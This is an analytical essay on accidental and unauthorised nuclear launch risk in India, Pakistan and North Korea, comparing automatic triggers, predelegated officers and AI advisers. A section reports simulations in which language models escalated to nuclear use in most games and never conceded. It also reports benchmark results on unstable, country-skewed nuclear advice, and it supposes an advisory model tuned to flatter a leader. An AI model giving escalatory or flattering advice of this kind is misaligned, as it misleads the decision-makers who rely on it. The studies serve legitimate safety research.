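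India's armed forces may have had a more serious accident during that fighting. Outsiders have linked Kirana Hills, near the Pakistani air base at Sargodha, to nuclear weapons storage. On 12 May 2025 the Indian air force's operations chief denied hitting the site. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer during the conflict, said that a loitering munition "must have" struck one of the hills by accident, according to Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026).

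A loitering munition is a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself by hitting it. Chauhan said India had sent many of them to look for radars around Sargodha, about 10 kilometres away. Each could search for about two hours and would come down somewhere if it found nothing. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) identifies the weapon as probably an Israeli-designed Harop.

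Chauhan offered a likely explanation that did not come from a published inquiry. If he is right, a drone following a simple rule struck a suspected nuclear site because nobody had adequately planned for what it would do if it found no radar. That failure would roughly fit the definition of brittle, since the drone may have passed every test of its ability to find radars. Pakistan had no way to tell a stray drone from a deliberate attack on its arsenal.

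### Evidence on Pakistan and North Korea

No comparable public inquiry exists for a Pakistani or North Korean missile launcher, but that doesn't show whether their forces are safer or more careless than India's. India has courts where a dismissed officer can sue and a state auditor that publishes unfavourable results. In 2017, for example, the auditor reported that 6 of 20 Akash air-defence missiles test-fired in 2014 had failed. Any comparison of known accidents would therefore make India look worse, partly because India discloses more.

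Pakistan's best-known military accident was the explosion of an army ammunition depot at Ojhri, near Islamabad, in April 1988. It sent rockets into the surrounding city and killed about a hundred people. The government never published the full inquiry, which is a precedent for keeping findings secret. The accident is otherwise weak evidence about Pakistan's nuclear forces today, because it happened decades ago, an ammunition depot is unlike a command system, and the nuclear forces have a separate organisation and regular screening of staff.

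Some recent evidence suggests that Pakistan exercises its automated systems. In February 2026 its air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise with AI-enabled networks and drones that worked alongside crewed aircraft. Officials described the setting as "highly contested, congested and degraded", according to Sahar Khan. Testing with jammed or broken communications is sensible, but the air force hasn't published how often the systems failed or whether crews noticed the failures.

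North Korea has a long public record of rocket failures. Most of its 2016 tests of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed. In April 2017 another missile crashed in Tokchon, a North Korean city, shortly after launch. North Korea did not acknowledge the crash, and Western analysts identified the site from satellite images months later. But when satellite launches failed in May and August 2023, state media admitted it within hours. A third attempt that November reached orbit.

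North Korea's engineers can learn from failures they can see. When a rocket falls into the sea, they know something is wrong and can study the flight data. But a fault in a dead hand could stay hidden for decades because the system would never have to act. The country's missile tests are therefore better evidence that it persists after failures than that it can find hidden faults.

### Air defence in May 2025

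India's air-defence network is the strongest evidence that one of these states can run complicated automation in combat. The army's Akashteer and the air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System combine radar reports into a shared picture and help commanders assign weapons to targets. Both were in use in May 2025, when Pakistan sent drones and missiles towards Indian bases and cities over several nights.

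India's government press office later claimed that Akashteer had enabled the armed forces to stop every incoming projectile. That is hard to reconcile with a military briefing on 10 May, which acknowledged limited damage at four air bases. Pakistan claimed far more damage, but it also had a motive to exaggerate. A collection of press clippings circulated by DRDO, the state agency that developed the Akash missile, praises the missile as a fully Indian achievement and lists its range and warhead, but it isn't an independent assessment.

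India has not published the figures needed for a proper assessment, including how many targets the network tracked, how many it missed or misidentified, and how often officers overruled it. The network still appears to have worked well enough to be useful. It connected many radars under attack, and India reported no friendly aircraft lost to its own missiles in the fighting.

In February 2019, during a clash with Pakistan, an Indian air-defence missile shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter near Srinagar, killing all six crew and a civilian on the ground. The Pioneer's *IAF court for sacking of Grp Capt for 2019 missile hit* reports that the inquiry examined the helicopter's identification equipment, which signals to friendly radars, and that a court martial later ordered the dismissal of the base's chief operations officer. Because the disaster was visible, India could compare later performance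 with it.

Air defence gives engineers many such chances to learn. A network that tracks a hundred aircraft a day makes 3,000 identifications in a month, and officers can check most of them against flight plans. They can fire at target drones, study the wreckage and try again. One night of drone attacks provides more examples of the real task than a nuclear command system may get in its lifetime. A missed drone can also kill people, but the country can usually still fix the network afterwards.

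Success at air defence therefore shows that India has capable engineers and can link sensors, but it is no substitute for the trials that nuclear command lacks. Some of the skill would transfer, especially to automated communications, which operators can test every day by sending messages. A system for deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way would still have no test equivalent to firing air defences at a target drone.

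### Patriot crews in 2003

Frequent testing and plenty of money don't guarantee that operators will question a machine. The American Patriot, a radar-guided system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, had been in service for almost two decades when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Britain's military inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought the computer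 would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after its system falsely detected a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that Patriot units had by then begun keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When the false track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired because it was still set to do so automatically.

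In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, which was about 1 in 20,000 coalition flights but 18% of the eleven targets it engaged. The share was high because real targets were rare, as with a warning radar's false alarms.

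The Board also found that training exercises had repeatedly revealed the identification problems before the war, yet nobody had fixed them. More testing would not have helped much, because the army had failed to act on the evidence it already had.

Patriot also stopped missiles aimed at coalition troops, and a crew that hesitated over every track might have let one through. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the effect of automation depends partly on display design and on operators' training and culture, which suggests that better preparation could have kept most of the benefit. That preparation would have had to include drills in which the computer was wrong and the correct response was to override it.

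### Crews who don't report faults

India, Pakistan and North Korea would find testing and training harder because all three probably have few people who understand both the software and nuclear operations. These people would have to build the system, test it and teach crews to question its output. People who test software they wrote tend to overlook their own mistakes. A separate team could check their work, but it would need its own experts with access to the same secrets.

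Fear of punishment can also keep crews from reporting false triggers. Suppose a system has run for 3,000 crisis days and its log contains no false triggers. If crews report only one in three, because reporting the others would end their careers, the log supports only the claim that false triggers occur less than about once every 330 crisis days, rather than once every 1,000. The government wouldn't know to make this correction. Airlines in many countries limit this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially, usually without punishment.

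In May 2025, a new North Korean destroyer capsized during its launch at Chongjin while Kim Jong Un watched. He called the accident a criminal act, and state media announced the arrest of several officials within days. The shipyard refloated and relaunched the ship in about three weeks. Fear of punishment can evidently speed up repairs once everyone has seen an accident, but an engineer who is the only person to notice a fault in a nuclear launch system has much less reason to report it, particularly if the leader has already been told that the system is reliable.

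India's treatment of the BrahMos officers is milder, but it could have a similar effect. Officers who expect dismissal without a full hearing may keep quiet about the next unclear procedure, or they may follow the rules more carefully. No public evidence shows which has happened. There is no comparable case to examine for Pakistan.

Sahar Khan proposes that India and Pakistan adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defence. During an unclear alert, crews would get a second confirmation before engaging more targets. The two militaries would then tell each other what their systems had engaged or misidentified. These exchanges could give both sides practice at admitting errors when less is at stake. It would be harder to find time for the pause in a nuclear system, because missile flight times in South Asia are so short.

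## Whether crude automation, predelegation or advanced AI is more dangerous

Crude automation, predelegation and advanced AI could each cause a nuclear launch that no leader wanted. An automatic trigger might fail rarely but fire every weapon at once. Predelegation gives a group of officers many chances to make a smaller mistake. An AI adviser can't launch anything, but its advice might mislead a leader into ordering a launch. No state publishes failure rates for such systems, so any ranking of their dangers relies on how they work, on invented numbers and, for AI, on experiments with simulated crises.

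Suppose a state has twenty nuclear weapons and a capital that an enemy could isolate. It has three options:

- A rule-based trigger fires all twenty weapons if sensors register nuclear explosions and the capital stays silent for a set time.
- Twenty officers hold one weapon each and may fire if they lose contact with the capital under stated conditions.
- The leader keeps the decision but relies on a language model, or other machine learning, to assess the attack and suggest replies.

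This comparison assumes that advanced AI only advises, because that is its more likely role. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists India and Pakistan among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If an advanced AI had the power to launch, it would share the main danger of the automatic trigger, because one fault could fire every weapon it controls.

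### Six ways to compare them

| | Automatic trigger | Twenty officers | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken launch | The rule misreads an event its designers did not foresee | An isolated officer misjudges what has happened | The leader accepts a wrong but convincing analysis |
| Unauthorised launch | Few people have access, but one insider could fire everything | Twenty people have the means to fire | Unlikely, unless the software can also send orders |
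| Sabotage or hacking | An enemy who knows the rule can fake its conditions | A false message may fool some officers | An enemy can tamper with the training data, the inputs or the model |
| Weapons released by one fault | All twenty | Usually one | As many as the leader orders |
| Chance to stop | Very little once the conditions hold | Each officer can hold back, but the capital may be unable to recall him | The leader can refuse if he has time and other information |
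| Failure to retaliate | One broken sensor or link can disable all twenty | Some officers may die or refuse, but probably not all | The software may dismiss a real attack |

A mistaken launch follows the rules but relies on false information, while an unauthorised launch breaks the rules. Under predelegation, a launch can be both. If an officer may launch only after the capital has fallen, and he launches because he wrongly believes it has, he has made an honest mistake but has also used authority he did not yet have.

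A trigger built from old electronics, with no connection to outside networks, gives a hacker far fewer ways in than an AI system, which needs data, updates and a model that may have come from abroad. But an enemy could fool the trigger without touching its software, by cutting a cable and feeding a false signal to a few sensors.

Separate officers are the best guarantee that someone will retaliate. If each of twenty officers had a 50% chance of surviving and firing, and those chances were independent, the chance that nobody fired would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. An automatic trigger that worked 95% of the time would fail in one attack out of twenty. The real risk that no officer fired would be higher than one in a million, because an enemy might kill many of them at once. Still, a government that fears failing to retaliate more than it fears a mistake has reason to prefer officers.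 They are also useful if the leader survives, because crews who already hold the codes only need to hear his order.

### The case against each

Crude automation looks the most dangerous because it can launch weapons without anyone's approval. Suppose that during a crisis one of the state's own weapons explodes by accident and the blast cuts the lines to the capital. The system would correctly detect a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact, then fire twenty weapons at a country that had not attacked. A person in the bunker might wonder why there had been only one explosion, and why it was at a weapons store. But none of the three states is known to have such a system, and one that a leader switched on only in a crisis would have few chances to fail.

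Predelegation looks worst because it is the most likely of the three to exist, and because an ordinary war could bring it into effect. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, points out that almost every major American military operation since 1991 has opened with strikes on radars, communications and leaders. If the United States fought North Korea that way, it could isolate missile officers within hours without meaning to attack the nuclear forces. An automatic trigger that required nuclear explosions would not fire, but officers with instructions for a loss of contact would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Predelegation's main advantage is that they could decide not to. American and British officers held such authority during the Cold War, and none misused it.

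Advanced AI looks the most dangerous of the three because it could influence every decision, including whether to use nuclear weapons first, whereas a dead hand affects only retaliation. An enemy's AI could also lead a weaker state that fears better tracking to predelegate launch authority or build an automatic trigger.

### Twenty officers and one trigger

As an illustration, suppose that in each crisis, each of 20 officers has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly launching his one weapon. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2.0%, and the average number of weapons launched per crisis is 20 × 0.001, or 0.02. If the trigger launches all 20 weapons together and has a 0.5% chance of firing wrongly, a wrongful launch is only about a quarter as likely, but the average number of weapons launched is 0.005 × 20, or 0.1, which is five times as many.

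| System | Chance of any wrongful launch in a crisis | Expected weapons per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty officers, 0.1% error rate each | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| Trigger, 0.05% error rate | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| Trigger, 0.5% error rate | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Trigger, 3% error rate | 3% | 0.60 |

Measured by either any use or total use, the trigger is safer than the officers if its error rate is below 0.1% and more dangerous if the rate is above 2.0%. Between those rates, the ranking depends on which measure is used.

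Counting any use makes sense if one wrongful launch would lead to a full nuclear war. Suppose that launching twenty weapons always leads to full war and launching one sometimes does. If the trigger's error rate is 0.5%, the officers are more likely than the trigger to cause a full war when a single launch escalates more than about a quarter of the time. A single launch might well escalate that often in South Asia. India's 2003 doctrine promises "massive" retaliation for a nuclear attack, although Indian leaders might respond with less if they believed that a lone Pakistani officer had made a mistake. A single North Korean weapon landing on Seoul or an American city could also lead to a war that ended the regime.

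Crises are too rare for any government to measure these error rates precisely enough to choose between the systems. Officers would be easier to assess than a trigger, because every crisis tests all twenty of them, but showing with 95% confidence that each officer's error rate was below 0.1% would still take about 150 crises without an error. A state without such evidence should prefer the system whose mistakes it has some chance of surviving. This principle favours officers over a trigger, unless the state expects any single launch to end in full war.

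### Officers who act on an automated warning

The calculation assumed that officers make mistakes independently. An automated warning system that sends the same alarm to every officer would break that assumption, because one false alarm could mislead all twenty.

Suppose the warning system has the same 0.5% chance of a false alarm in a crisis as the trigger, and each of the 20 officers who receive the alarm has only a 10% chance of firing. The chance that at least one of them fires is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so one officer's caution makes little difference. Adding the mistakes officers make on their own brings the chance of some wrongful use in a crisis to about 2.4%, which is higher than for officers alone or for the trigger.

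The expected number of weapons depends on how much officers trust the alarm. If each has a 10% chance of acting on it, the figure is 0.03. If all of them always obey, it rises to 0.12, slightly more than for the trigger, because the officers then correct none of the machine's errors and add their own. Automation bias makes officers more likely to obey, and so does isolation, since an officer who has lost contact with the capital may have nobody else to ask.

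Two-person rules also protect less than they seem to, because they guard against one rogue officer much better than against a false alarm that both officers see. If each officer has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly wanting to fire, both will want to in about one in a million crises. But if both see the same false alarm, and each has an independent 50% chance of believing it, they will agree to fire on a quarter of false alarms.

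A state could instead use the machine to restrain officers. Suppose a lock stops any officer from firing until sensors confirm a nuclear explosion. If the sensors give a false confirmation in 0.5% of crises, and half the officers would then fire, the chance of any wrongful use is 0.5%, lower than with officers alone. The expected number of weapons wrongly fired is 0.05, lower than with the trigger. However, a broken sensor could prevent retaliation. The lock would also suit India's strategy of retaliation better than Pakistan's plans to stop an invasion.

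No public evidence shows that Pakistan or North Korea sends automated nuclear warnings to officers with standing authority to fire. Pakistan's merged command picture and its preparations for self-sufficient units would give it some of the parts of such a system. North Korea could one day link its delegation clause and its digital command network in a similar way. This arrangement is more plausible than a full dead hand because automated warning and delegated authority already have separate uses, and officials could connect the two without thinking of it as automated launch.

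### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. The models played 18 games against each other, and each played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted the other side's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. They chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a disobeyed order, and told only that model about the change.

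At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was mild in open-ended games and lost all four of them, but it won six of the eight with a fixed final turn. Its typical peak action rose from nuclear signalling in the open-ended games to a threat of strategic nuclear attack in those with a deadline. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because the program's accident rule had made an already extreme choice worse. In one of those cases, it had selected a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. A government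 that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines could conclude that it was safe, but might then get very different advice in a crisis with a few minutes of warning.

These results are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real leader. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with invented states and conditions for victory. The briefings gave leaders personalities, including a high tolerance for risk, and some told a player that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been playing the part. The deadlines also came with particular stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the stories. No humans played, so there is no direct evidence of whether people would have behaved better in the same game.

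The results of the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues are less alarming. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Of these, 76 were about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. In those scenarios, eight models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses across all topics.

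Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The advice also changed with the country the model was advising. The table gives the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

| State receiving the advice | Average of eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
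| India | 11.2% | 6.0% | 16.3% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% | 55.0% |

Jensen and colleagues caution that these differences are not necessarily bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter an invasion. But a Pakistani or North Korean official who consulted such a model might mistake a repetition of his country's reputation for fresh analysis. The highest figures for both states came from GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model that either could download. ERNIE 4.5, another open-weight Chinese model, was the least likely of the eight to choose a nuclear option overall, so neither low cost nor origin predicts a model's advice.

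The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until he got it. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

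The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games, each with about 31 decisions, while the benchmark counted single answers. If every decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include at least one nuclear strike (1 − 0.98³¹), which is only half of what he found. The rest probably comes from the accidents, the pressure to win and opponents who kept escalating. A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a small risk in each answer would add up for a leader who consulted a model repeatedly.

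The benchmark's fixed options left out private messages, conditional offers and requests for more information. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some escalation questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it 19% of the time and usually proposed a mixture of the listed actions. There was no human comparison group here either. Both studies used English rather than Urdu, Hindi or Korean, and the language may matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

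### False confidence and better advice

A leader can see that a trigger is crude, but may not notice when advanced AI is wrong, because its wrong answers can come with the same fluent prose, reasons, maps and probabilities as its right ones. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls the result false confidence. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, sees automated launch as a well-understood danger that states can forbid fairly easily. He worries more about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems, whose output may inform a nuclear decision without the leader knowing that AI produced it.

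Errors can build up across connected programs. Suppose one program identifies launchers in drone images, a second summarises enemy movements and a third estimates the chance of an attack. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 86% of the time. The leader may see only the last program's confidence level for its own answer. Shanahan expects small mistakes to have effects that are hard to predict as more systems are connected, and he warns that enemies could add to the problem with faked recordings of political or military leaders.

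AI could also narrow the choices leaders consider. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that software may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative solutions. A human decision would then be a weak safeguard, because a leader could reject every option listed and still not think of telephoning the enemy.

The opposing case is that leaders already make these decisions with poor information. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* interviews Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former American officials who worked on nuclear arms control. Vaddi argues that faster detection and analysis could give a president a few more minutes, which might let him wait out an attack instead of responding at once. Software could also track which targets had already been destroyed, so that a leader would order fewer weapons. McGuire considers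 AI hugely beneficial for early warning but wants a person to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan also accepts that AI could make warning more reliable and warheads safer.

This case deserves weight because the alternative to an AI adviser is a tired staff with several contradictory reports. It is most convincing for tasks whose results people can check, such as noticing that a radar has failed or listing which of the state's own units have reported in. It is less convincing for judging an enemy's intentions because there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems well, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

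The benefits also depend on the country. Vaddi was mainly describing the United States and suggested other nuclear powers might have less reason to use AI in this way. India has several institutions that could challenge a program's conclusion. In North Korea, officials may be afraid to contradict Kim Jong Un. An accurate program could then be valuable, but its developers would have careers to protect and might adjust it until it gave answers he liked.

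Advanced AI is therefore less dangerous than a crude trigger if it only advises and several people can question the advice. It could be more dangerous than predelegation if a leader with five minutes to decide treated its output as an instruction, because the leader's order could release the whole arsenal rather than one officer's weapon.

### Would safer arsenals help?

The three dangers share a cause. A state that doubts its weapons or its communications would survive has a reason to delegate, to automate or to look for faster analysis. Press describes how attempts to protect a vulnerable arsenal during a crisis can themselves bring on a nuclear war:

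- A higher alert lets crews respond quickly, but it also lets them respond to a false alarm.
- Dispersing missiles makes them harder to destroy. But a scattered force is safe from an attack on its leaders only if people below them can launch it, and this makes unauthorised use more likely.
- Switching on emergency communications keeps orders flowing, but an enemy may take it as a sign that a launch is close and strike first.

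An enemy could provoke these steps by damaging a command system without destroying it. Even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets linked to its missiles and bombers. Press thinks that poorer states' command systems may be more vulnerable than their weapons. He also argues that Pakistan and North Korea need more from their command systems than a state that plans only to retaliate. To use a few nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war, they would have to follow the battle for days or weeks, know which of their weapons had survived, send a limited plan to the units holding them, judge its effect and then negotiate. Moderate damage could make all this impossible and push them towards handing over authority early.

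More survivable forces should weaken that pressure, but they bring other risks. In the 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wanted the United States to protect its forces through higher alert, dispersal and mobility, but he admitted that these measures would make an accidental war more likely (Narang and Sagan, *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, 2022).

With the illustrative numbers, expanding the dispersed force from twenty officers to forty would raise the chance of at least one wrongful launch from 2.0% to 3.9% per crisis. Submarines are harder to find than trucks, but they carry complete weapons to places where the capital may struggle to reach them. Extra warheads make it less likely that one attack could destroy them all, but they give a rival a reason to build more and leave the state with more weapons to guard.

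Protecting the command system looks like a better option. Buried cables, several radio links, backup headquarters and a successor in a separate place would make a leader less likely to lose contact with his forces. None of these measures adds a weapon or gives another officer the means to fire. But they cost money, and an enemy who noticed leaders moving to a backup headquarters might still think an attack was coming.

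For India, a few submarines with reliable communications could remove most of the remaining reason to respond quickly. Making the arsenal harder to destroy would help Pakistan less, because it plans to delegate launch authority early largely to stop an Indian invasion, and its short-range missiles would still have to be near the front. North Korea could hide twice as many launchers and still fail to retaliate if only Kim could give the order. It would gain more from a trusted successor with his own means of reaching the missile crews, but that successor would also be well placed to replace Kim.
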